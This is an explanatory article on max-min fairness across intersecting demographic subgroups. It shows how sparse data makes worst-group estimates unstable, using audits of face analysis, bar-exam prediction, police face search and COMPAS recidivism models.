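# Max-min fairness for intersecting groups and how sparse data limits it

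## What max-min fairness asks for and how subgroups multiply

Max-min fairness is a rule for choosing between machine-learning models when every available model serves some groups better than others. It picks the model under which the worst-served group does best. The rule has older versions in political philosophy and welfare economics. In machine learning, it is an alternative to the more familiar aims of serving people well on average and giving all groups the same results.

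Ordinary training, or average-loss training, adjusts a model until its mean loss over all examples is as small as possible. Machine-learning papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Loss is a number for how badly the model does on an example; in the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. A group that supplies 1% of the examples carries 1% of the weight in the mean, so a model can fail every member of that group and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) named the combination of high overall accuracy and low accuracy for a minority "representation disparity". Its opening example is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make systematically more errors on minority accents.

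### The objective and its rivals

Let f stand for a model, g for a group, and U_g(f) for the utility of the model to that group, meaning how well f serves the people in g taken together. Accuracy is the usual stand-in. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, write the max-min objective as

max_f min_g U_g(f)

It reads from the inside out. For one model, find the group with the lowest utility and note that number. Do the same for every model on offer, and keep the model whose number is highest. Many papers write the same aim in terms of L_g(f), the average loss in group g, and call it minimax fairness:

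min_f max_g L_g(f)

The two formulas pick the same model whenever each group's loss is a fixed constant minus its utility, as error rate is one minus accuracy. In practice, their choices can differ slightly. Accuracy changes in jumps and training methods need a smooth objective, so Lahoti and colleagues state their goal in utility but train on a loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer. The model with the lowest worst-group cross-entropy need not have the highest worst-group accuracy.

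An invented example shows how the criteria disagree. Three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a population, and the entries are accuracies.

| | Group A (60%) | Group B (30%) | Group C (10%) | Average over people | Gap between best and worst | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 90% | 60% | 90.0% | 35 points | 60% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 0 points | 70% |
| Model 3 | 86% | 82% | 75% | 83.7% | 11 points | 75% |

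Someone who cares about the average would choose Model 1, and someone who wants parity would choose Model 2. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of parity, under which a model is fair if its performance for every group is within some small distance of its overall performance. For Model 2, that distance is zero. Max-min fairness favors Model 3 despite its 11-point gap, because no other model on the list would raise the bottom group above 75%.

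All three groups do worse under Model 2 than under Model 3, including the group that parity might have been expected to help. This is called levelling down, and it isn't specific to this example. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a minimax model is always at least as good for every group as any equal-error model from the same set of models. If a model gives every group the same error e, its largest group error is e. The minimax model makes the largest group error as small as possible, so none of its group errors can exceed e. Diana and colleagues also observe that one way to build the best equal-error model is to find a minimax model and then deliberately worsen its predictions for the groups that are doing better. They ask the reader to imagine doing this with a model that predicts which children are at risk of abuse, where most of the families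 concerned are already disadvantaged and nobody gains from the extra mistakes.

This is a strong argument against parity of errors but a weaker one against parity of outcomes. When a model is used to allocate loans or college places, accuracy may be the wrong measure of utility, because the records that define a "correct" prediction can reflect unequal treatment. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) defend parity between groups on this ground in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, arguing that where poverty and racism have lowered some applicants' measured performance, a model that accurately predicts that performance perpetuates the unfairness.

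Max-min fairness can also increase the total number of errors. In the table, moving from Model 1 to Model 3 prevents 15 errors in group C per 1,000 people, but adds 54 in group A and 24 in group B. Whether preventing those 15 errors justifies 78 new ones is a moral question. Under max-min fairness, it does if the 15 fall on the worst-served group, but that is far from obvious.

The max-min objective also doesn't always pick out a single model. If two models both give group C 75% accuracy, but one gives the other groups 76% and the other gives them 85%, the objective ranks the two models equally. Diana and colleagues break such ties by capping every group's error and then minimising the population's overall error under that cap. Raising the cap slightly can sometimes reduce overall error a lot. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) instead takes the models that minimise the worst group's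 error and, among those, minimises the error of the second-worst group, on the view that concern for the disadvantaged should not stop after one group.

The choice of utility also matters. Suppose a bank cared only about false positives, the people a model wrongly flags as likely to default. A model that never flags anyone has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it is minimax optimal. Diana and colleagues note that this makes the pure objective trivial, so for false positives they minimise overall error while keeping every group's false positive rate below a set limit.

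A shared model has three advantages over a separate model for each group, although separate models would also satisfy the minimax criterion by giving each group the best model for itself. Separate models require groups that do not overlap. They also require the system to know a person's group when it makes a prediction, which the law can forbid in fields such as credit and insurance. Finally, each separate model learns only from its own group's data, while a shared model can learn from everyone's, which matters more as the groups get smaller.

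### Where the rule comes from

John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their class, talents or luck. He argued that they would reject any rule that lets some people have less so that the total can be larger. Under his difference principle, they would accept social and economic inequalities only if these benefit everyone, in particular the least advantaged. Economists and social choice theorists have a simpler version, the egalitarian rule, which ranks states of the world by the utility of the worst-off individual. Hashimoto and colleagues applied Rawls's idea to machine learning by treating predictive accuracy as a resource to distribute.

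Max-min fairness in machine learning corresponds only loosely to Rawls's difference principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, the principle governs the economic institutions of a society that already secures equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and it distributes income, wealth and positions of power. That scope is much broader than a speech recogniser's. On one point, the machine-learning version is closer to Rawls than the egalitarian rule is. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, stress that Rawls meant a least advantaged *group*, within which gains and losses may offset each other, and not the single worst-off person. Max-min fairness likewise gives priority only between groups, since U_g(f) averages within each group. Rawls admitted that drawing the boundary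 of the group was a serious difficulty and would be somewhat arbitrary. Machine learning has the same difficulty, because what max-min fairness does depends on which groups go into the formula.

### From marginal groups to subgroups

The analysis usually starts with a list of protected attributes, which are traits such as race, sex or age that should not lead to worse treatment. Everyone who shares one value of one attribute forms a marginal group, such as all women. Everyone who has the same value for every attribute on the list forms a subgroup. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of white women older than 60.

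Subgroups matter because a marginal group's utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the subgroups inside it, and that average can hide a subgroup with much lower utility. For example, a model could be 85% accurate for women overall but 88% accurate for nine women in ten and 58% accurate for the tenth. Kimberlé Crenshaw had already made a related point in legal and social theory in the 1980s, when she introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe how racism and sexism together harm Black women in ways that neither explains alone.

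A marginal group's average cannot fall below that of its worst-off subgroup, so a minimum that holds for every subgroup also holds for every marginal group. Someone who applies the max-min rule to the subgroups therefore does not need to check women, or people over 60, separately.

This considerably reduces the number of groups to check. With p protected attributes of two values each, there are 2^p subgroups. If partial combinations count too (such as women of any race, or older women of any race), each attribute can take either value or stay open, which gives 3^p − 1 groups after excluding the whole population. For p = 10, there are 1,024 subgroups but 59,048 groups when partial combinations are included. Foulds and colleagues give the general formula and prove a similar inheritance property for their own criterion, which bounds the ratio between any two subgroups' chances of an outcome.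 Criteria that weight each group by its size lack this property, so all 3^p − 1 groups must be checked.

Even the smaller number grows quickly. Ten attributes is a realistic assumption. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) put the typical number along which discrimination is prohibited at 10 to 20, and 20 binary attributes would give over a million subgroups. Few real attributes have only two values. Himmelreich and colleagues work through a European audit with three binary attributes, a three-valued gender category, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Those six attributes, which don't include age, produce 2,592 subgroups.

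### How 10,000 people thin out

Data sets do not grow in step with the number of subgroups. Suppose a data set has 10,000 people, a respectable size for an audit, and we divide them in two different ways. In the first, each attribute splits every existing group in half. In the second, each attribute has a 10% minority, independent of the others, and the smallest subgroup is the people who belong to all the minorities.

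| Binary attributes (p) | Subgroups (2^p) | People per subgroup, even splits | Expected people in the smallest subgroup, 10% minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 625 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | about 312 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 | 0.000001 |

Even splits are the most favorable case, and they still leave an average of about ten people per subgroup at p = 10. Chance alone would nearly always leave at least one of the 1,024 subgroups with two people or fewer.

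With 10% minorities, the smallest subgroup's expected count becomes very small at the third or fourth attribute. An expected count of 1 at p = 4 means that the sample has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that subgroup, which would leave its utility undefined. Real attributes are seldom independent, so actual counts can be higher or lower than these. For instance, minority ethnicity and minority religion may go together, which makes the subgroup with both larger, and the subgroups with only one smaller, than independence would predict.

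What thin data does to a measurement follows from a standard formula, which Himmelreich and colleagues apply to this problem. If a model's true accuracy for a subgroup is u and the sample holds n of its members, the standard error of the measured accuracy (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is

√(u(1 − u)/n)

If u is 0.8, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points with 2,500 people, 2.3 points with 312, 4 points with 100 and 12.6 points with 10. Halving the error takes four times as many people.

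Ten people are too few for almost any purpose. A model that is right 80% of the time for a subgroup has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right and about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer, so the same model could appear to need no improvement for that subgroup or to be failing it badly. The standard error formula can also understate the uncertainty at this size, because an auditor has to substitute the measured rate for the unknown u, and a measured rate of 100% gives a standard error of zero. With one person, the measured accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

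Max-min fairness requires finding the lowest of many rates, which means telling subgroups apart as well as estimating each rate. If one subgroup's true rate is 80% and another's is 75%, the sample needs about 560 people from each for the difference to reach even two standard errors. That is roughly 18,000 people for 32 evenly filled subgroups and 570,000 for 1,024. The lowest of many noisy measurements also tends to be lower than the true minimum. Some measures of utility reduce the usable sample further. A false negative rate, for example, includes only people who have the condition the model predicts. If one person in five has it, a subgroup of 312 provides about 62 usable cases.

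The shortage of data also affects training. A program that puts extra weight on a subgroup with only ten people in the data can learn the peculiarities of those ten without getting better at serving new members of the subgroup.

One way to avoid sparse data is to stop protecting the smallest subgroups. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) takes this approach, proposing to guarantee fairness for large subgroups and for the marginal groups. Other criteria multiply each subgroup's disadvantage by its share of the population, so tiny subgroups barely count. Max-min fairness does neither, and treats a subgroup of ten the same as a subgroup of ten thousand. In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Gohar and Cheng (2023) note that max-min fairness includes every subgroup but suffers from data sparsity as the number of attributes increases. (They are referring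 partly to a metric, the lowest subgroup's score divided by the highest, but the point also applies to the objective.) Němeček and colleagues repeated the criticism about sparsity in 2026. The formula shows that max-min fairness leaves nobody out, but how much harm sparsity does is an empirical question. The answer depends on who is in the data, how many attributes define the subgroups and how the system looks for the worst-off subgroup.

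## Bar exam predictions: finding inequality that single attributes hide

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier passes every Black man and every white woman and fails everyone else. Half of each race and half of each gender pass, so auditors who check one attribute at a time miss the inequality.

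| Pass rate | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares pass rates finds 50% for each race and 50% for both men and women, yet no Black women or white men pass. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

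When the four subgroups are equally large, parity by race and parity by gender together require only that Black men pass at the same rate as white women, and Black women at the same rate as white men. The gap between the first pair's rate and the second's can be anything from 0 to 100 percentage points without violating either condition. A max-min audit would examine the lowest of the four rates, which is zero when the gap is 100 points.

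The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found that standard training methods can produce similar violations on real data. In the best-known audit of combined attributes, analyzing race and gender separately revealed some inequality but greatly understated it.

### Commercial face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that label a photographed face as male or female. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company.

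One existing benchmark, released by the US government, had too few darker-skinned women to measure error rates for them precisely. They made up 4.4% of its 500 people, or 22 women, so a measured error rate of around 20% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the analysis combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, or about 270 people, which lowers the standard error to about 2.5 points.

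| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

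A reader could guess from the single-attribute rows that darker-skinned women fare worst, but would probably underestimate their error rate. IBM's service had an error rate 6.8 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding both differences to the rate for lighter-skinned men gives about 19% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.7%. For Face++, the same calculation gives about 6%, but the actual rate was 34.5%. Single-attribute rates can also mislead readers about who is affected. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned faces overall, yet its lowest error rate was for darker-skinned men.

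The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on just the 437 South African members, who included both skin groups and had consistent photographs. Darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates, from 23.8% for Microsoft to 36.0% for Face++. Microsoft's service made no errors on anyone else, but the set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and zero errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin tone itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which the companies had not described.

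When researchers repeated the audit in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. On this benchmark, the new versions lowered the error rate for darker-skinned women, the worst-served subgroup, by between 17.7 and 30.4 points without raising it for any other subgroup. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate for every company, but the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup error rates had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original audit, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women, respectively, and none of the lighter-skinned men.

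### The law school model

In *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) turned this kind of audit into a general measurement. They form subgroups from every combination of the protected attributes and compute a metric, such as the pass rate, for each one. They divide the lowest value by the highest to get the min-max ratio. A ratio of 1 means all subgroups have the same value, and a ratio near 0 means at least two are far apart. They cite Rawls as the inspiration for looking at the worst case, and adapt the ratio to rankings and to models with more than two possible answers.

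Their worked example is a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, which US lawyers must take to practice. The data come from Linda Wightman's 1998 national study of law students. TensorFlow's *Pandas DataFrame to Fairness Indicators Case Study*, a tutorial for Google's machine-learning software, describes the model as a neural network whose only inputs are a student's law school admission test score and undergraduate grade average. The model receives neither race nor gender, so any gaps between groups come from differences in their scores and grades.

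Ghosh and colleagues compare false negative rates. Among students who passed the exam, this is the share the model had predicted would fail. A law school or employer that relied on the predictions would wrongly turn these students away.

Taken one attribute at a time, the rates are 0.63% for women and 1.74% for men, and 1.02% for white students and 2.58% for nonwhite students. The eight subgroups look like this:

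| False negative rate | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.24% | 3.87% | 0.72% | 0.38% |
| Men | 1.95% | 6.53% | 2.68% | 1.49% |

The error rate for Black women is 3.87%, the second highest of the eight groups and more than two and a half times the 1.49% for white men, even though women as a whole have a much lower error rate than men. The 0.63% average for women hides this because few of the women are Black. If Black women made up more than about 16% of the women who passed, their errors alone would push the average above 0.63%.

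Combining attributes explains only part of what the larger table shows. The comparison by race has two categories, white and nonwhite, whereas the subgroups use four. When TensorFlow reports each race separately, the rates are already about 5% for Black students and 1% for white students, so an auditor could have found most of the disadvantage of Black students by looking at race alone, with finer categories. Adding gender shows how that disadvantage divides between Black men and Black women. Ghosh and colleagues warn against merging small minorities into one general "protected" category, and the nonwhite figure illustrates the problem, since it averages Asian women at 0.24% with Black men at 6.53%.

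The choice of metric matters at least as much. The tutorial also reports AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen student who passed than to one who failed. AUC is 0.58 for Asian, Black and Hispanic students and 0.60 for white students. An auditor who looked only at AUC would see almost no difference between these groups and would mainly notice that the model predicts poorly, since random guessing gives 0.5.

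### How firm the ratio is

The lowest false negative rate is 0.002398, for Asian women, and the highest is 0.065327, for Black men. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.0367, which Ghosh and colleagues report as 0.036. They conclude that the model "fails to achieve intersectional fairness" on this metric.

The published rates come without student counts, but they allow a good guess at them. One error among 417 people gives 0.002398, which matches a published rate to six decimal places. Likewise, 26 errors among 398 people fits the rate for Black men, and 25 among 646 fits the rate for Black women. These counts are inferred, and multiples of them would fit equally well, such as two errors among 834 people instead of one among 417. The tutorial provides some support for the inferred counts. It puts the false negative rate of Black students about 380% above that of white students, and the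 inferred counts give 51 errors among 1,044 Black students, or 4.89%, which is 378% above the white rate. This agreement supports the inferred proportion of Black men to Black women, but it would also hold if both counts were twice as large.

If 417 is the right count of Asian women, the numerator of the ratio depends on a single student. One error in 417 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00006 to 0.013, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample. With the rate for Black men held fixed, the ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.2. One more error among the Asian women would double the observed ratio to 0.073, and one fewer would make it zero. If the true rate for Asian women is 1 in 417, about 37% of samples of this size would contain no errors and give a ratio of zero, whatever the rate for Black men.

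The highest error rate is much more certain. The interval for 26 errors among 398 people runs from about 4.3% to 9.4%, which alone would move the ratio only between 0.025 and 0.056. Nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the best-served subgroup, whose error rate does not affect max-min fairness.

The main finding about Black women also holds up. The interval for their rate is about 2.5% to 5.7%, and even the lower end is well above the 1.5% for white men. It's less certain which subgroup is worst off. The rates for Black men and Black women differ by 2.7 points, or 1.8 standard errors, so a system that focused on Black men would probably be helping the right subgroup, but Black women might have come out worst off in another sample.

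### Why the ratio is a poor guide to the objective

The min-max ratio depends on both the best- and the worst-served subgroups, whereas the max-min objective depends only on the worst, so a change can improve one but not the other. Suppose a new version of the law school model wrongly predicted failure for ten more Asian women and changed no other predictions. White women would then have the lowest rate, 0.0038, and the ratio would rise from 0.037 to 0.058. This is levelling down, and it would leave the max-min objective unchanged because the rate for Black men, the worst-served subgroup, would stay the same.

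The ratio also depends on whether the metric counts errors or correct predictions. The true positive rate, the share of successful students whose success the model predicted, is 93.5% for Black men and 99.8% for Asian women, a ratio of 0.94. That is close to equality and well above the 0.8 that US employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb for pass rates. For the same predictions, the ratio of false negative rates suggests extreme inequality. Under max-min fairness, Black men are the worst-off group with either metric, since they have both the highest false negative rate and the lowest true positive rate.

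Both versions are correct. A low error rate can still mean a large relative disadvantage. At least in this sample, a Black man who passed was 27 times as likely as an Asian woman who passed to have been predicted to fail. But a reader who sees only a ratio cannot tell how many people the model wrongly predicted would fail, or whether the worst-off subgroup's error rate is high.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that combining attributes inevitably produces tiny subgroups, and suggest that future work add tests of statistical significance and rules of thumb for forming subgroups. They also note that their method does not account for people who belong partly to several groups, such as multiracial people, and that it requires sorting ages into bands. In the law school model, the ratio is unstable even for a subgroup of 417 people, because errors are so rare.

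### A police face search in 2025

Němeček and colleagues wrote in 2026 that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections of attributes. One exception is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the software British police use to search for suspects. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

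The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of different software, and searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 custody images. In one part of the test, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was a false positive. The software gives each possible match a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of searches that returned a false match was as follows:

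| False positive rate | Asian | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Both genders | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 2.7% |

The software appeared to do worse for women when results were split only by gender, and worse for Asian and Black people when they were split only by ethnicity, with no statistically significant difference between those two ethnic groups. Both results are misleading. The gender difference was significant only among Black people, with a rate of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Black men had a far lower rate than Asian people of either gender, even though Black people had the highest average rate of any ethnic group.

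The figure for Black women comes from 60 people. The National Physical Laboratory estimates the standard error at 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. Each volunteer supplied nearly ten photographs on average for this part of the test, but ten photographs of one woman give an auditor much less information than one photograph each of ten women. Sixty people were enough to detect this difference because it was so large, but they would have been too few to detect a difference of two or three points.

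In the same audit, the ratio and the objective clearly diverge. At each threshold, Black women had the highest false positive rate, except where every subgroup's rate was zero, and no subgroup had a lower rate than white men.

| Threshold | Black women | White men | Min-max ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 8.4% | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 1.6% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0 |
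| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined |

Among the thresholds where the min-max ratio is defined, 0.70 is the fairest by that measure, even though nearly three-quarters of searches for Black women return a false match there. By the max-min objective, 0.70 is the worst of the five thresholds and 0.90 is the best. But raising the threshold also makes the software miss more people who are in the database. The share of true matches it finds drops from 99.8% to 91.9%, and at 0.90 the rate is lowest for Black men, at 83.0%. Whether Black women or Black men are the worst-off subgroup therefore depends on whether false matches or missed matches are being measured.

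It also depends on whose utility is at stake. A false match mostly harms the person in the database who becomes a possible suspect, rather than the unknown person in the photo police submit. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, but not always. Who bears most of the harm also depends on whom the police are looking for, so an audit of the algorithm alone cannot settle it. With equal numbers of searches for each subgroup and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrongly returned top matches and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to resemble arrest records, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

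The Home Office published the results in December 2025 and said it had bought a new algorithm, which police could use at settings with no significant demographic variation. It also requested an inspection of how police use the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, the inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

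### Correcting one attribute at a time

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested how trying to close a gap on one attribute, such as race, affects the gap on another, such as sex. They applied 11 methods for making models fairer to five data sets on income, reoffending, loan default and use of health care. Each data set had two protected attributes, sex and either race or age. They trained four kinds of model, repeated each experiment 20 times with new random splits of the data, and measured the gaps between groups on the 30% of examples kept out of training.

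Improving fairness for one attribute made it worse for the other in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in as many as 88.3%. The deterioration was large in 29.1% of scenarios on average. This can happen with reweighting, one of the 11 methods, which gives some training examples more weight than others, for example to balance the data between men and women. A second set of weights, chosen to balance the data by race, can undo that balance. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treated both attributes together when they tested whether the methods could reduce inequality between subgroups.

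Handling two attributes at once reduced accuracy hardly any more than handling one, but it reduced the F1-score about twice as much. The F1-score combines how many of a model's positive predictions are right with how many of the actual positives it finds. Accuracy can hide this loss when one answer is much more common than the other, as in the income data, where about three-quarters of people earn $50,000 or less. In 18.4% of cases on average, the methods made the model both less fair between subgroups and worse at prediction.

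These results are a good reason to check every attribute after correcting one, but they don't show what happened to the worst-off subgroup. Chen and colleagues measure fairness by the gap between subgroups, which also widens when the best-served subgroup gains and nobody loses. They also use only two attributes with two values each, which makes four subgroups, in data sets of 7,214 people or more. The results therefore provide little evidence about the harder case of correcting for five or ten attributes at once, when many of the subgroups have almost no one in them.

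## Recidivism predictions: training for the worst-off known group

Closing the gap between groups is an indirect way to help the worst-off group. When every training example has a group label, the training program can help that group more directly by measuring each group's loss and putting more weight on the group with the highest loss.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) set out this approach for classification in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. They treat each group's average loss as a separate objective. A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. Among the Pareto optimal models, they choose the one whose largest group loss is smallest. They also prove that, under convexity conditions on the models and losses, every Pareto optimal model minimises some weighted sum of the group losses. A program can therefore search for the right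 weights, one per group, and use ordinary training to fit a model to each set it tries.

Martinez and colleagues gave an algorithm for adjusting the weights but, according to Diana and colleagues, did not analyze whether it converges. Diana and colleagues gave an algorithm with a proof of convergence and tested it on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica alleged in 2016 that the tool was biased against Black defendants, and compiled arrest data from Broward County, Florida. Diana and colleagues used 4,904 of these records to train new models that predict whether a person will reoffend within two years, but did not test the commercial score itself.

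Martinez and colleagues restrict their method to problems with trustworthy labels, meaning labels unaffected by discrimination. Arrest data may not meet that condition, since police find more crime where they patrol more. Max-min training on such data improves the prediction of recorded reoffending for the worst-served group, but the records may differ from what people in that group did.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

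Diana and colleagues describe training as a game between two parts of the program. The "regulator" holds a weight λ_k for each group k, and the "learner" fits models. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner finds the model h that minimises Σ_k λ_k ε_k(h), where ε_k(h) is the average loss in group k.
2. The regulator measures each group's loss under that model and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × ε_k(h)), where η is a step size.

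The weights start at the groups' shares of the data, so the first model is the one that average-loss training would produce. After T rounds, the program has T models. Its output is a random choice among them, each with probability 1/T.

Suppose two groups of equal size start with weights of 0.5, and the first model has an error of 0.4 for group A and 0.2 for group B. With η = 1, the regulator multiplies A's weight by e^0.4, or about 1.49, and B's by e^0.2, or about 1.22. Dividing the results, 0.746 and 0.611, by their sum gives new weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. This division does not affect the learner's next step.

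Suppose a second model has errors of 0.20 for A and 0.42 for B. Under equal weights, its weighted error was 0.31, slightly higher than the first model's 0.30. Under the new weights, its weighted error is 0.30 and the first model's is 0.31, so the learner picks the second model. Group B now has the larger error, and the next update moves the weights back to about 0.495 and 0.505.

Neither model does well by the max-min standard, since their largest group errors are 0.40 and 0.42. Choosing between them by coin toss does much better, with expected errors of 0.30 for A and 0.31 for B. This is why the output is random, and the guarantee applies only to the mixture. An agency that drew one model and kept it could leave one group with an error of 0.40 or more. Drawing a model afresh for each person keeps the guarantee, but two defendants with identical records may then get different predictions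 by chance, which could be hard to defend in court.

Because the groups may overlap, a person's weight in training is the sum of λ_k/|G_k| over all the groups they belong to, where |G_k| is the number of people in group k. Dividing by group size lets a small group influence training, but it also concentrates weight on few people. If a group of ten and a group of 1,000 have the same λ, membership in the smaller group adds 100 times as much to a person's weight as membership in the larger one.

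### How many rounds it takes

To prove that the game works, let v be the smallest achievable value of the largest group error, and scale the weights to sum to 1. The learner's model then has a weighted error of at most v in every round, because the learner can always choose the max-min model. That model's largest group error is v, and a weighted average of its group errors cannot exceed the largest of them.

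The regulator's rule has a well-known property. Over T rounds, the average weighted error falls short of the average error of the hardest group by at most √(ln K/(2T)), for a suitable η. The hardest group's average error over the T models is exactly its expected error under the random mixture. So the mixture's largest group error is at most

v + √(ln K/(2T))

Setting the second term equal to a tolerance ε and solving for T gives the bound in Diana and colleagues' theorem:

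T = ln K/(2ε²)

With p binary attributes, there are K = 2^p subgroups, and ln K = p × ln 2. Each added attribute doubles the number of subgroups, but the number of rounds grows only in proportion to p. For ε = 0.01, each attribute adds about 3,466 rounds.

| Binary attributes (p) | Subgroups (K) | Rounds for ε = 0.01 | Average COMPAS records per subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 6,900 | 1,226 |
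| 5 | 32 | about 17,300 | 153 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 34,700 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 69,300 | 0.005 |

A computer can easily fit a small linear model 34,700 times. Judging by the last column, data becomes the limit well before computing power does. The bound covers only how well the program solves the problem on its training data. Diana and colleagues give a separate bound on errors for new people, which depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

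The proof also assumes that the learner finds the exact best model in every round. This is true for linear regression with squared error, where the weighted problem can be solved exactly and quickly. For classification, no efficient method is known for exactly minimising the number of wrong answers, so Diana and colleagues use substitutes such as logistic regression and call the algorithm "a principled heuristic" in those settings, which include COMPAS. *M²FGB* applies a related min-max approach to gradient boosting, which builds a model in many small steps.

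### Results on arrests, bicycles and crime rates

On the COMPAS data, Diana and colleagues protected race and sex at the same time, as overlapping marginal groups. Each person belonged to one racial group and one sex, and the regulator kept a weight for each group. Combinations such as Black women had no weight of their own, so a subgroup could have a higher error than any marginal group without the results showing it.

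Under max-min training, group error rates ranged from about 0.295 to about 0.325. An existing algorithm that equalises error rates gave every group an error rate between 0.38 and 0.39. Even the group with the highest error under max-min training would therefore have had at least 55 more wrong predictions per 1,000 people under the equal-error algorithm.

Equality alone does not explain error rates of 0.38. The models received group labels as inputs, so in principle someone could have taken the max-min predictions and randomly reversed some of them for the better-served groups until every group's error reached about 0.325. Diana and colleagues explain that the equal-error algorithm had to raise the better-served groups' errors and, with simple linear classifiers, could do so only by using a model that was worse for everyone. The comparison therefore shows how badly a real equal-error method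 can perform, but it overstates how much equality must increase error.

Data on bicycle rentals in Seoul provide a cleaner comparison. The task was to predict how many bikes people would rent in each of 8,760 hours, with the four seasons as the groups. The model was a linear regression, for which the algorithm's guarantee holds. Equal-error training usually requires negative weights on some examples, which makes this kind of regression intractable, but here the weights happened to stay positive. The only difference between the two solutions was that equal-error training raised the errors for winter and autumn to match the largest error under max-min, without improving predictions for spring or summer.

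Diana and colleagues also predicted violent crime rates in 1,594 US communities, grouped by the largest racial group in each. They report that average-loss training began with a mean squared error of 0.3 for communities where Black residents were the largest group and 0.005 for those where white residents were. Max-min training reduced the highest error for any group to just under 0.02. Three of the groups ended with nearly the same error, and the error for communities where white residents were the largest group was slightly lower.

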